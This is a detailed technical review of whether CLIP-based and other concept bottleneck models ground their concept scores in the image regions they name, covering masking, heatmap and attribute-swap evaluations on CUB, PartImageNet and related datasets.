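In *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues compared the concept scores of an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 with existing labels for birds (CUB), animals (AwA2), and everyday objects and animals (RIVAL). They also trained an extra layer on a small number of labeled photos to correct the scores.

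| Dataset | Number of concepts | Class accuracy | Concept accuracy | Concept accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 312 | 75.8% | 24.4% | 63.5% |
| AwA2 | 85 | 90.1% | 49.0% | 81.1% |
| RIVAL | 18 | 95.6% | 58.9% | 77.5% |

Concept accuracy is much lower than class accuracy on every dataset, and lowest for birds, at 24.4%. This figure may be the share of the highest-scoring concepts that are correct, which would make it less alarming but still poor. It is probably not the share of correct yes-or-no answers. Most of the 312 concepts are absent from any one bird (its throat can't be both entirely red and entirely blue, for example), so answering "no" every time would be right far more often.

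Selvaraj and colleagues found that CLIP often assigns a bird's main color to the wrong parts. For one orange and black bird, seven of the eight highest-scoring concepts described an orange bill, upper tail, throat, breast, forehead, wing and upper body. The eighth was "a black coloured throat", which contradicts the orange throat. After training, the list included a black wing and a black nape. The original scores seem to reflect the bird's orange color but not which parts are orange.

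For an image of a chimpanzee, the highest-scoring concepts included hooves, tusks and horns. The listed scores were all 0.012 or 0.013, close to the 0.0118 that each concept would get if a total of 1 were split equally among all 85. CLIP barely distinguished between the concepts, so their order means little.

The improvement after training suggests that the encoder holds more information than the ordinary score uses, since the encoder stays frozen and the added layer reads the average of its patch tokens. But the training also rewards giving all photos of a class similar concept scores. A layer could do this by identifying the species and giving high scores to its usual attributes, including those that a particular photo doesn't show. Concept accuracy and hallucination can then increase together, especially on AwA2, where the labels describe each species rather than each photo.

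Debole and colleagues compared three automatic annotators with human labels for birds and faces (CelebA), and with the known contents of computer-generated scenes (Shapes3d). Precision is the share of concepts marked as present that are actually in the image, and recall is the share of concepts in the image that the annotator marks as present.

| Annotator | Birds: precision, recall | Faces: precision, recall | Generated scenes: precision, recall |
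|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 53%, 58% | 58%, 65% | 32%, 30% |
| Grounding DINO | 97%, 90% | 56%, 54% | 18%, 64% |
| LLaVA | 92%, 66% | 69%, 67% | 13%, 13% |

These are "macro" averages, which for yes-or-no concepts usually give equal weight to "present" and "absent". Random verdicts would then have a recall of 50%, so CLIP's 58% on birds is only slightly better than guessing. CLIP's results also benefited from a small classifier for each concept, which Debole and colleagues trained on the embeddings and used instead of a plain cutoff on the score.

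The other two annotators look far better on birds, but LLaVA was also given extra information. Its prompt stated the class before asking about the concept, so it could have answered from the species name alone, without using the photo. Debole and colleagues use the same 112 attributes as Koh and colleagues, who gave every photo of a species the same labels. If Debole and colleagues also use those labels, an annotator gets credit for naming a species' attributes even when the photo doesn't show them. Such a test can't detect the errors that Kazmierczak and colleagues looked for, so the annotators that score highest on it could still hallucinate.

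### What people find in the highest-scoring photos

Yang and colleagues, whose model LaBo scores concepts written by GPT-3, had people check CLIP's choices. For each concept, crowd workers looked at the ten photos that CLIP scored highest and marked the ones that the concept described. The share they marked is the concept's "groundability". The test covered 100 concepts per dataset, taken from those with the largest weights in the classifier, and three people judged each concept.

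Groundability averaged 14.1% across 11 datasets, or between one and two photos out of ten. It was 15.6% on birds. Yang and colleagues nonetheless describe their concepts as "largely coherent, factual, and groundable by CLIP".

Strict or confused raters can explain part of the low result. Pairs of raters agreed about 70% of the time, and they flagged some concepts as nonsensical or full of unfamiliar words. But in the study's "factuality" comparison, raters judged the same kinds of phrases on ordinary photos of the class that GPT-3 was describing, and they marked the concept as present in 24.0% of photos overall and 28.0% of bird photos. Picking photos of the right species was therefore a better way to find a concept than picking the photos with the highest CLIP scores. Skin lesions were an exception, with 15.1% for photos of the class and 18.8% for CLIP's selection.

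LaBo's selection procedure, which favors concepts that separate the classes, seems to lower groundability further. When Yang and colleagues picked concepts at random instead, groundability rose from 14.1% to 22.5% on average and from 15.6% to 23.1% on birds. They suggest that the selected concepts are more specific and so harder for CLIP to match.

### Can a few human labels correct the scores?

Many models filter their concept lists, but the filters don't necessarily check whether CLIP can detect the concepts. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), for instance, discards phrases that are longer than 30 characters or too similar to one already on the list. The phrase "loud, rasping voice" would pass both tests, even though an image can't show what a voice sounds like.

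*Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) keeps a photo's label only if it belongs to a calibrated set of reliable labels, and creates additional training samples for concepts that have become too rare. This should remove many doubtful labels, but it may not help with a woodpecker whose head is hidden, because the species can make a wrong label look reliable.

Human labels offer a more direct correction. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, start from the idea that CLIP's embeddings are more reliable than its individual verdicts. They have people label the concepts in a few photos and pass these labels on to photos with similar embeddings. The method uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates both a value and its uncertainty. How much a labeled photo with embedding z affects a new photo with embedding z′ depends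 on the distance between them:

$$K(z,z') = a^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\|z-z'\|^2}{2\rho^2}\right)$$

Training fits the scale a and the distance ρ. The similarity is 61% of its maximum at a distance of ρ and about 1% at 3ρ. A photo far from every labeled one therefore gets an uncertain prediction, and the researchers can use this uncertainty to choose which concepts to label next.

Debole and colleagues compared this model, using 340 labeled photos per dataset, with LaBo, the label-free CBM of Oikarinen and colleagues, and an ordinary CBM trained on labels for every photo. The table gives the AUC for concepts, where guessing scores 0.5.

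| Model | Birds | Faces | Generated scenes | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| CLIP embeddings with 340 labeled photos | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| CBM with all labels | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

(The 2025 paper lists an AUC of 0.25 on birds for both LaBo and the label-free model. Values that far below guessing suggest that it measured a different quantity under the same name.)

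A few hundred labels clearly improve concept detection. The result on birds is again hard to interpret if all photos of a species share the same labels, because photos of one species tend to have similar embeddings and the method would just give each photo its species' attributes. The gains on faces and generated scenes are stronger evidence, since those labels describe individual images. These gains agree with the earlier finding that CLIP's embeddings often contain attributes that its ordinary score doesn't reflect.

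The label-free CBM also shows that class accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model detects concepts. Its concept AUC on birds was worse than chance, but its F1 score for species, which combines precision and recall, was 0.67, close to the 0.69 of the CBM trained on all the labels. In the 2025 experiments, Debole and colleagues built the label-free model on an image network that had already learned to classify the same species, which helps explain its high class accuracy.

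### When context is good evidence

Relying on context is not always a mistake. If most photos of red-headed woodpeckers show the head, recognizing the species is a good reason to expect a red head in the next photo. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{visible} \mid \text{photo})}{P(\text{hidden} \mid \text{photo})} = \frac{P(\text{visible} \mid \text{species})}{P(\text{hidden} \mid \text{species})} \times \frac{P(\text{pixels} \mid \text{visible, species})}{P(\text{pixels} \mid \text{hidden, species})}$$

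Suppose that the head is visible in 95 of 100 photos of a species. A score that depends only on the species, and not on the head region, would indicate a visible head in all 100 and be wrong only for the five in which the head is hidden. Accuracy on ordinary photos would be 95%, so the problem would go unnoticed. A useful test therefore needs photos of the right class in which the concept isn't visible. Another option is to delete the region and see whether the score changes, as *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) does.

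Context can also be legitimate evidence for the class. Kazmierczak and colleagues suggest that CHILI lowered accuracy on ImageNet and MonumAI because surroundings help to identify objects and buildings. For example, a canoe is more likely to be on water than in a kitchen, so a classifier can reasonably use the water as evidence. But an explanation is misleading if it lists "a wooden paddle" as the reason when the score came from the water.

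CLIP's scores are good enough for some purposes, and they work best when photos with the concept show different kinds of things from photos without it. In the ImageNet test by Kazmierczak and colleagues, a photo with the part would outscore a photo of the other class about 96% of the time, again assuming normal distributions. Someone searching a mixed collection for wheels will mostly find vehicles, and most of these will have visible wheels. But the score is a poor guide to whether a particular car's wheels are in the frame.

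CLIP also seems to do better with properties of a whole object than with properties of its parts. The orange bird in the example from Selvaraj and colleagues was largely orange, and the errors were about where the color was. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026), which learns concept scores from CLIP's features, maps where two concepts are active in photos of indigo buntings. For "a blue-gray body", the strongest response fell on the bird 96.7% of the time, while the map for "a red face", which the species lacks, hardly overlapped with the bird at all. This is a good result for a color that covers most of the animal, but any point on the bird counted as correct, so the test doesn't show whether CLIP could locate a red face on a species that has one.

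Debole and colleagues suggest that it also matters how often a phrase appears in a model's training data, and give hair colors and eyeglasses as concepts that probably appear often. They did not report results for each concept, so this remains a hypothesis. It would fit the earlier finding that CLIP distinguishes colors better than materials and patterns, which web captions mention less often.

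## Do concept bottleneck models look at the region that their concepts name?

Kazmierczak and colleagues found that CLIP's scores barely depend on whether a part is visible, but they compared different photos, some with the part and some without. Other researchers test more directly whether concept bottleneck models (CBMs) look at the part a concept names. They delete the part from a photo, measure how much of the concept's heatmap falls on the part, or generate pictures of birds with one attribute changed. Most CBMs do badly on these tests, including many that don't use CLIP.

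### Deleting the part

*On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes a CBM that gave "gray forehead" a probability of 86.4% for one photo from CUB. After the researchers removed the bird's whole head from the picture, the probability was still 82.7%.

Even the drop of 3.7 points may have little to do with the forehead. Any hole in a photo can change a network's output, so a proper test also deletes an area of similar size elsewhere. If s is the concept's score, the effect of the part itself is

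$$\big[s(\text{photo}) - s(\text{part deleted})\big] - \big[s(\text{photo}) - s(\text{other area deleted})\big] = s(\text{other area deleted}) - s(\text{part deleted})$$

If deleting a piece of the wing also lowered "gray forehead" to 82.7%, the effect of the forehead would be zero.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) measured how much a concept's score, which runs from 0 to 1, changed when they blacked out the part it names and when they blacked out a different part. In each CUB photo, they masked the area around a part's marked center, stopping where the center of another part was closer. They made the same comparison with whole objects in COCO photos.

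| Dataset | Model | Change when its own region is masked | Change when another region is masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Plain CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB | CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB | ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO | Plain CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | ProbCBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

(A concept embedding model, or CEM, represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. ProbCBM represents it by a probability distribution.)

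On birds, all the models gave almost the same results whichever part the mask covered. In one example, the predicted tail color stayed the same after the mask covered the tail, and Raman and colleagues suggest that the model inferred it from the body or head. The plain CBM did better on COCO, perhaps because the objects in a scene vary more independently than the parts of a bird.

The size of the changes is harder to interpret than the difference between the columns, because the averages include concepts that are absent from the photo, and masking should not change their scores. If a fifth of the concepts were present, even a perfect model's scores would change by only 0.2 on average when the mask covered the right part.

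*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* reports a similar test without a control area. The researchers drew boxes around parts and set the pixels inside to zero. They used only concepts that GPT-4o judged to be present. On CUB, the label-free CBM of Oikarinen and colleagues kept 87% of its score on average, and VLG-CBM, which takes its concept labels from an object detector, kept 90%. On a dataset of skin diseases, where the box covers the lesion, the two models kept 81% and 89%.

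These percentages make the models look less sensitive than they are. Before comparing the scores, the researchers passed each raw score t through a sigmoid, which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

$$\sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The label-free model's score on CUB fell by 0.11 on average, with 87% retention, so it went from about 0.86 to 0.75. The corresponding raw scores are about 1.8 and 1.1, a loss of roughly 40%. Even a raw score of zero would count as 58% retention. Deleting the region therefore had a clear effect on the label-free model, but without a control area there is no way to tell how much of the effect came from losing the part and how much from the black box.

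Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) included such controls in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. They blurred parts instead of blacking them out, and compared the result with blurring a random area or an unrelated part. A CEM's concept scores fell by 0.034 when the blur covered the part the concept names, 0.017 when it covered a random area and 0.031 when it covered an unrelated part. Yet blurring the named part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. Someone checking the concept scores to find out why the prediction had changed would have seen almost no difference.

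### How much of the heatmap falls on the part?

Heatmaps avoid the problem of damaged photos, because the picture stays as it is. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, score them with the energy pointing game (EPG), which measures the share of a heatmap that falls inside the right region. Let $A^+$ be the heatmap with negative values set to zero, and let M be 1 inside the region and 0 outside. Then

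$$\text{EPG} = \frac{\sum_{h,w} M_{h,w}\,A^+_{h,w}}{\sum_{h,w} A^+_{h,w}}$$

A score of 100% means that the whole map lies inside the region. To see what counts as a low score, take a flat heatmap with the same value c at every pixel of an H × W image:

$$\text{EPG}_{\text{flat}} = \frac{c\sum_{h,w} M_{h,w}}{c\,HW} = \frac{\text{area of the region}}{\text{area of the image}}$$

A flat map, which contains no information about location, has an EPG equal to the fraction of the image that the region covers. If a woodpecker's head covers 1% of the photo, an EPG of 30% would be a strong result, even though most of the map's energy lies outside the head. In one of Alshami and colleagues' examples, the map for "reptile foot" has an EPG of 5.8%. Reptile feet cover 4.8% of the image on average in that dataset, so a flat map would do nearly as well.

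Alshami and colleagues trained six kinds of CBM with human concept labels on CUB and on two datasets of objects with labeled parts, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part. All six use ResNet-50, an ordinary image network, without CLIP. Five reached a concept accuracy of at least 95% on every dataset, while the sixth, MCBM, reached 72% on CUB and 77% on Pascal-Part. High accuracy is easier to reach because most parts are absent from most photos. Based on the part counts for the training photos, answering "absent" every time would be right about 92% of the time on PartImageNet and 91% on Pascal-Part.

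The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, which weights the network's last grid of features by their effect on the concept's score. Alshami and colleagues report EPG scores of around 40% on CUB, 16% on PartImageNet and 5% on Pascal-Part. They also tried two other heatmap methods. Averaging their results over the six models gives slightly different figures for Grad-CAM:

| Dataset | Flat heatmap | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input × Gradient |
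|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 8–20% for most species | 34% | 64% | 27% |
| PartImageNet | 7.3% | 15% | 22% | 12% |
| Pascal-Part | 5.4% | 6.5% | 8.4% | 5.3% |

The flat-map values for the last two datasets are the average sizes of their parts. On Pascal-Part, the real heatmaps are hardly better than flat ones. On PartImageNet, Grad-CAM heatmaps put about twice as much weight on the part as a flat map would, and Guided Grad-CAM heatmaps put three times as much.

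The CUB scores probably measure whether a map falls on the bird, not whether it falls on the named part. CUB has outlines of whole birds but only single points for their parts, and the region sizes Alshami and colleagues list for it are those of whole birds. If they used these outlines, a score of 40% means that 40% of the map fell somewhere on the bird. A red-headed woodpecker covers 10.4% of the photo on average, so 40% is better than a flat map would score, but a map for "red head" would get a full score if it highlighted only the tail. Much of the fall from 40% to 5% across the datasets therefore reflects the size of the regions.

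Grad-CAM is also too coarse for many of the parts. With an input of 224 × 224 pixels, the last layer of ResNet-50 has a 7 × 7 grid, so one cell covers 2% of the image. About half of the 89 parts in Pascal-Part are smaller than that on average. An eye covers about 0.3%, so even a map spread evenly over only the cell that contains the eye would score about 15%. Input × Gradient scores each pixel separately, so it doesn't have this limit, but it did no better than a flat map on Pascal-Part.

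The choice of heatmap method also changes which model looks best. Alshami and colleagues ranked the six models by EPG under each method and compared the rankings with a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. On CUB, the Input × Gradient ranking had a correlation of −0.03 with each of the other two. On Pascal-Part, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM agreed closely, at 0.94, but their correlations with Input × Gradient were −0.37 and −0.26. With only six models, a correlation below about 0.89 could plausibly be due to chance. The EPG scores can't show which model is best grounded, but they are low on the two part datasets under all three methods.

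Huang and colleagues cropped each photo to the bird, drew a 90 × 90 pixel box around the heatmap's peak, and checked whether the box contained the marked part. Plain CBMs built on eight image networks passed this test for 12% to 26% of concepts. If the crops were 224 pixels wide, a box around a random point would contain a given part about 16% of the time. The five convolutional networks did slightly better than that and the three transformers slightly worse, but the transformers may have been at a disadvantage because the heatmap method, a variant of Grad-CAM, was designed for convolutional networks.

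### Swapping one attribute

A blue jay has a blue crown, so a model can report the crown's color correctly by recognizing the species. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) removes this shortcut by using generated pictures of birds with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown.

Image generators tend to draw an ordinary blue jay even when the prompt asks for one with a yellow crown. Bader and colleagues therefore generated two pictures at once, one of a blue jay with a yellow crown and one of any bird with a yellow crown. The generator makes a picture by removing random noise in small steps. Both pictures started from the same noise, and at each step the researchers averaged the two predictions of what to remove wherever those predictions were similar. They gradually reduced this averaging so that the pictures could develop separately, and kept only the first picture.

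Bader and colleagues generated 500 pictures for each combination of species and attribute and kept the 50 in which another model was most confident of the new attribute. People then checked samples, and the researchers dropped any attribute that was clearly right in fewer than 90% of them. The finished set has 38,400 pictures of 33 species.

A CBM still listed a blue crown for the blue jay with a yellow crown, and its full list of concepts was identical to the one for an ordinary blue jay.

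Alshami and colleagues ran their six CBMs on the whole set. They measured how often each model detected the new attribute and how often it correctly reported that the old one was gone. Subtracting the second figure from 100% gives the share of pictures in which the model still reported an attribute that was no longer there:

| Model | Reports the new attribute | Still reports the old attribute |
|---|---|---|
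| Plain CBM | 28% | 39% |
| CEM | 33% | 48% |
| AR-CBM | 34% | 50% |
| SCBM (amortized) | 34% | 48% |
| SCBM (global) | 31% | 49% |
| MCBM | 33% | 41% |

All six models reported the old attribute more often than the one in the picture. If some attributes are more common than others, that could explain part of the difference, since a model that ignored the picture would report common attributes more often. But differences in frequency cannot make a model that looks at the right region fail two thirds of the time to detect a new attribute that people clearly see.

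The second column is harder to interpret because a model might misclassify the generated blue jay as another species and list that species' attributes. It would then usually omit the blue crown and be scored as correct, even though it hadn't detected the change. The figure for MCBM's detection of new attributes is also unreliable, because it varied widely between training runs.

### Why models without CLIP fail too

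The CBMs that Alshami and colleagues tested did not use CLIP, so their poor grounding must have other causes. One is the concept labels. Koh and colleagues gave every photo of a species the same concepts, and most later work on CUB uses their labels. Saralajew and colleagues compared these with the original labels, for which one person had looked at each photo. The two sets matched on about 82% of photo-concept pairs, and on just 84% when the comparison kept only the labels the annotators were most certain about.

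A model that reported exactly what the annotators saw would therefore have a concept accuracy of about 82% on the species labels. CBMs typically reach 95%, and they can do this by recognizing the species and listing its usual attributes. Annotator mistakes cause some of the disagreement, so a perfect observer might score somewhat above 82%. But when a part is hidden in a photo, looking at it would only lead a model trained on these labels to make errors.

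Raman and colleagues show mathematically how correlated concepts make this possible. Suppose that a model already knows some concepts and wants to predict another, such as tail color, without looking at the tail. There are s cues among the known concepts. Each cue occurs with probability at least β, and when it occurs, it gives the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. A predictor that uses only these cues then has an error rate of at most

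$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s$$

The first term covers misleading cues, and the second covers photos with no cues, assuming that the cues occur independently. If each of ten cues occurs in 30% of photos and is 95% reliable, the error is at most 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 8%. The model would then be right about tail color at least 92% of the time without ever using the tail.

Saralajew and colleagues also measured how much information about the species the concepts contain. They trained classifiers to name the species from the annotators' labels for each photo alone. The best classifier was right 37.5% of the time, while CBMs on CUB often exceed 70%. The labels are noisy and record only "present" or "absent", so a model that detected the exact shade of a wing could legitimately do better than 37.5%. Still, the difference is large enough to raise the question of where the rest of the accuracy comes from.

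To find out, they limited how much of the image the network could use for each feature. A single feature can depend on most or all of the image in an ordinary ResNet-50, but only on a small square in a BagNet. They trained each network to predict concepts, froze it, and trained a simple classifier to predict the species from the concept scores alone.

| Network | Area that each feature depends on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from concept scores |
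|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

A 33-pixel square is about 2% of the input, roughly the size of one patch in CLIP's ViT-B/32. Limiting the features to such squares lowered species accuracy from 72% to 43%, which is close to what the annotators' labels support. Much of the species information in the ResNet's concept scores therefore seems to come from a wider view of the bird. The comparison is imperfect because a BagNet differs from a ResNet in more than its field of view, and very small squares can miss real evidence, such as the shape of a wing.

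A similar excess of information appears on PartImageNet. According to Alshami and colleagues, a classifier given only the dataset's 40 part labels can reach only about 12% accuracy on its 158 classes. CBMs that pass on only yes-or-no decisions reached 9% to 10%. CBMs that pass on continuous scores or vectors reached 71% to 75%, so those scores and vectors must contain much more information about the class than which parts are present.

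Local features do not ensure that a model uses the right part. Saralajew and colleagues checked where in the photo BagNet-33's evidence for each concept was strongest. The table shows how often this point was close to the part the concept names, after training on species labels and on labels for each photo.

| Part named by the concept | Trained on species labels | Trained on labels for each photo |
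|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With species labels, the network often used the head as evidence for the color of the body or tail. The head identifies the species well, and the species determines every other concept's label. Labeling each photo separately shifted the evidence toward the body and wings, but hardly helped with legs and tails. The experiment changed only the labels, so it is good evidence that species labels cause part of the problem.

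Huang and colleagues also blame pooling, because averaging the features of all regions mixes evidence from the head with evidence from the rest of the image. With a ResNet-18, replacing pooling with a search for the best-matching local feature raised the share of concepts that passed their heatmap test from 22.6% to 44.6%. Training the concept scores and the species classifier together seems to do further harm. Saralajew and colleagues found that joint training raised BagNet-33's species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered its concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%.

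Poor grounding also makes manual corrections to a CBM's concept scores less useful. If the score for "curved beak" actually reflects the species, the classifier learns to treat it as evidence for the species. A user who looks at the beak and changes the score will then alter the prediction, but not in the way the beak's shape should. Saralajew and colleagues argue this from their grounding results and did not test such corrections directly.

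### What does CLIP add?

Only the results for the label-free CBM involve CLIP's scores. In this model, an ordinary image network learns to reproduce those scores, so poor grounding could come from the scores or from the network.

The available comparisons don't show that learning from CLIP makes grounding worse. In Huang and colleagues' heatmap test, the label-free CBM did slightly better than the plain CBM with all eight networks, for example 29.5% compared with 22.6% for ResNet-18. In Raman and colleagues' test, neither model distinguished between the part a concept names and another part. However, the plain CBMs are a poor standard for grounding because they learned from labels that are the same for every photo of a species, so matching them is weak evidence in CLIP's favor.

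Replacing CLIP with an object detector also has mixed results. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* used GPT-4o to check whether the concepts that contributed most to each prediction were in the photo. On CUB, GPT-4o judged that 68% of these concepts were present for VLG-CBM, which learns from a detector, and 45% for the label-free CBM. But the highlighted area of the heatmap contained the named part only 54% of the time for VLG-CBM, compared with 65% for the label-free CBM. A model can therefore become more accurate about which concepts are present while relying less on the regions where they are visible.

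CLIP scores every photo separately, but its scores mostly reflect the species, so they can't replace the labels for each photo that improved grounding in Saralajew and colleagues' experiment. Much like a network that learns from species labels, one that learns from CLIP's scores can reproduce them well by recognizing the bird, and it gains little from looking at the part.

The problem is worse for small parts and fine attributes. If CLIP can't tell a curved beak from a straight one, training on its scores doesn't reward the network for using the beak region, however detailed the network's own features are. Training on human labels for each photo would at least do that.

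None of these deletion or heatmap tests covers models such as LaBo, which use CLIP's score directly as the concept score. The pictures with swapped attributes give some evidence about such models, because Bader and colleagues also used them to test a range of vision-language models of the kind that many CBMs rely on for their scores. They found that these could not reliably detect the new attributes either.

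## How reliable are CLIP's heatmaps and CLIP-generated names for small parts?

CLIP's heatmaps are much less reliable for small parts than for whole objects, and so are the names researchers use CLIP to give neurons inside other vision models. The heatmaps are coarse, so a bright area on a woodpecker's head doesn't reliably show that the head produced a photo's high score for "a red head". The names usually come from scores for whole images, so a neuron named "beak" may not be a beak detector.

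### How patch features become a heatmap

The simplest heatmaps compare each patch with the phrase separately. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* introduces EZPC, a method that builds its maps this way from RN50, one of CLIP's convolutional encoders. RN50's last layer has the same 7 × 7 grid as the ResNet-50 in the earlier heatmap tests, with cells of 32 × 32 pixels. EZPC passes each cell's feature through the pooling layer's projections, which gives it the same number of dimensions as an image embedding, and compares the result with a vector for the concept. It then sets negative values to zero and smoothly enlarges the grid of 49 values to the size of the photo.

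A head that covers 1% of the image fills at most half of one cell. Even if the map highlights only that cell, its intersection over union (IoU) with the head can't exceed 0.49. If the head lies across four cells and the map highlights all four, the IoU is 0.12.

A finer grid would not solve a second problem, which is that CLIP's training never compares a single patch with text. Pooling adds up the projected patch features $u_i$ with attention weights $a_i$. Ignoring the division into attention heads and the final scaling, the match between an image and a phrase with embedding v is

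$$u \cdot v = \sum_i a_i\,(u_i \cdot v)$$

Training compares only the total with text, and many sets of patch values give the same total. EZPC's map also shows $u_i \cdot v$ without the weight $a_i$, so a patch with almost no weight in pooling can be the brightest on the map while contributing little to the score.

In many vision transformers, a few patch tokens are much longer vectors than the rest. These high-norm tokens often belong to plain areas such as sky, and they hold information about the whole image instead of their own patch. As a result, a heatmap for "woodpecker" can have a bright spot in empty sky. Cosine similarity doesn't fix this, because it corrects for a token's length but not its content.

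The median filter in CHILI, the method of Kazmierczak and colleagues, removes such isolated spots, but it can also erase the highlight on a small part. A 2 × 2 group of bright cells fills at most four of the nine cells in any 3 × 3 block, so the median is dark, and the filter erases the group. In ViT-B/16, those four cells cover 2% of the image, twice the area of the woodpecker's head.

### EZPC's concepts and its test on birds

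EZPC explains why CLIP chose a class by splitting the class's score into contributions from several thousand concepts. With u as the image embedding, t as the embedding of the class name and $a_j$ as the vector for concept j,

$$\text{contribution}_j = (u \cdot a_j)\,(t \cdot a_j)$$

The second factor depends only on the class name, so a concept that suits the class can rank high even if the photo doesn't show it. For a photo of the sea, the top ten concepts included a hammock and a paddleboard, neither of which was visible.

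Each vector $a_j$ starts as the text embedding of its phrase. Training then adjusts the vectors so that the class scores resemble CLIP's, with a penalty for moving away from the phrases. On 100 ImageNet classes, the trained vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.65 with their own phrases, which is lower than the average of 0.69 between two different phrases in the original list. The 0.65 average therefore doesn't show that a trained vector is still closer to its own phrase than to any other, though it may be.

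EZPC's predictions matched CLIP's for 84% of bird photos and 72% of ImageNet photos. In the remaining cases, it explains a different classification from the one CLIP made. Removing the ten largest concept contributions changed the predicted class in 16.9% of photos, while removing ten random ones changed it in 1.4%. But the class score is the sum of the contributions, so removing the largest ones is bound to lower it more. This test can't show whether the concepts have the right names.

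The separate indigo bunting test described earlier compared the maps with outlines of whole birds. The brightest cell for "a blue-gray body" almost always fell on the bird, but only 50.7% of the map's total activation did. The test covered one species and two phrases the researchers chose by hand. Male indigo buntings are blue almost all over, so a map that responded to anything blue, or to any bird, could have passed.

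For "a red face", which the species lacks, the heatmap's brightest cell fell on the bird in only 1.7% of photos. These heatmaps were probably almost empty, because EZPC subtracts each patch's average over all concepts and then removes negative values.

A test of parts would need two phrases for the same bird, such as "a blue head" and "a blue tail", to see whether the bright cell moves from the head to the tail. CUB has the data for this test because it marks the positions of both parts. But on a 7 × 7 grid, the test would work only for parts at least a cell apart.

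### How often does a map find the right part?

*CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) compared heatmaps with outlines of parts. Its method explains an ordinary image classifier, such as ResNet-50. It adds a branch that learns to reproduce CLIP's image embedding from the classifier's features, then scores a phrase by comparing the branch's output with the phrase's embedding. For each of four layers, CE-FAM makes a candidate map by summing the layer's feature maps, each weighted by how strongly it affects the phrase's score. It then picks the map from the layer where masking the most important channels lowers the score most.

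The test used Broden, a collection of 63,305 images with outlines for objects, parts, colors and materials. For each map, Kuroki and Yamasaki computed the IoU with the correct outline at many brightness thresholds and took the area under the resulting curve (AUC). They then rescaled it so that a random map scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1:

$$\text{NRA} = \frac{\text{AUC} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{perfect}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

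A map counts as a hit if this normalized region accuracy (NRA) is above 0.5. These are the results for ResNet-50:

| Type of concept | Hits with the map CE-FAM picks | Hits with the best of the four maps |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 29.9% | 43.6% |
| Parts | 11.0% | 18.5% |
| Colors | 4.4% | 11.4% |
| Materials | 14.5% | 25.5% |

Picking the best of the four maps requires the correct outline, which a user doesn't have, so the first column is closer to ordinary use. CE-FAM's map finds about one part in nine. Results were even worse for colors, and Kuroki and Yamasaki suggest this may be because a few channels are enough to represent a color and adding more introduces noise. Both results are relevant to a phrase like "a red head", which combines a color with a part.

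Some of the errors may come from the classifier or the added branch. But the choice of encoder also matters. When the branch learned from SigLIP instead of CLIP, the average hit rate for the best of the four maps rose from 24.7% to 29.5%. Kuroki and Yamasaki observe that CLIP tends to respond to an image's prominent features, which makes finer concepts hard to predict. This fits the preference for large objects that Abbasi and colleagues measured.

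### Maps made by removing regions

Instead of matching patches with text, a method can remove patches and measure how much the score falls. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, first sort an image's patch tokens into clusters of similar ones. They then block all attention to one cluster in every layer, so that the class token can't collect information from it, and compute a new CLIP score $S_k$. With S as the original score, the weight of cluster k on the map is

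$$w_k = \frac{S - S_k}{\sum_j (S - S_j)}$$

This measures what the score depended on, so it doesn't require patch features that match text. To check the maps, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked pixels of ImageNet photos with noise, a few at a time. The area under the accuracy curve was 0.18 for these maps and 0.25 for Grad-ECLIP's. A lower value means that accuracy fell faster, because the pixels ranked highest were more important.

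However, that test used the names of whole classes, and every patch in a cluster gets the same weight. The paper's examples use seven clusters, so on the 14 × 14 grid of ViT-B/16 the average cluster has 28 patches, or 14% of the image. The woodpecker's head gets its own weight only if its about two patches form a separate cluster. The weight of a cluster that contains a high-norm token is also misleading, because blocking the cluster removes information about other parts of the image.

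Agarwal and colleagues used the maps to find out why CLIP misclassifies photos. They made a map for each wrong label and used outlines from a segmentation model to check whether it overlapped more with the foreground or the background. For foreground errors, they used GPT-4o to assess whether the correct and predicted classes look alike. On ImageNet, 9.1% of errors were background errors and 46.6% were confusions between similar-looking classes, such as a chimpanzee and a siamang. On CounterAnimals, a set of animal photos designed to test reliance on backgrounds, the shares were 6.7% and 60.4%.

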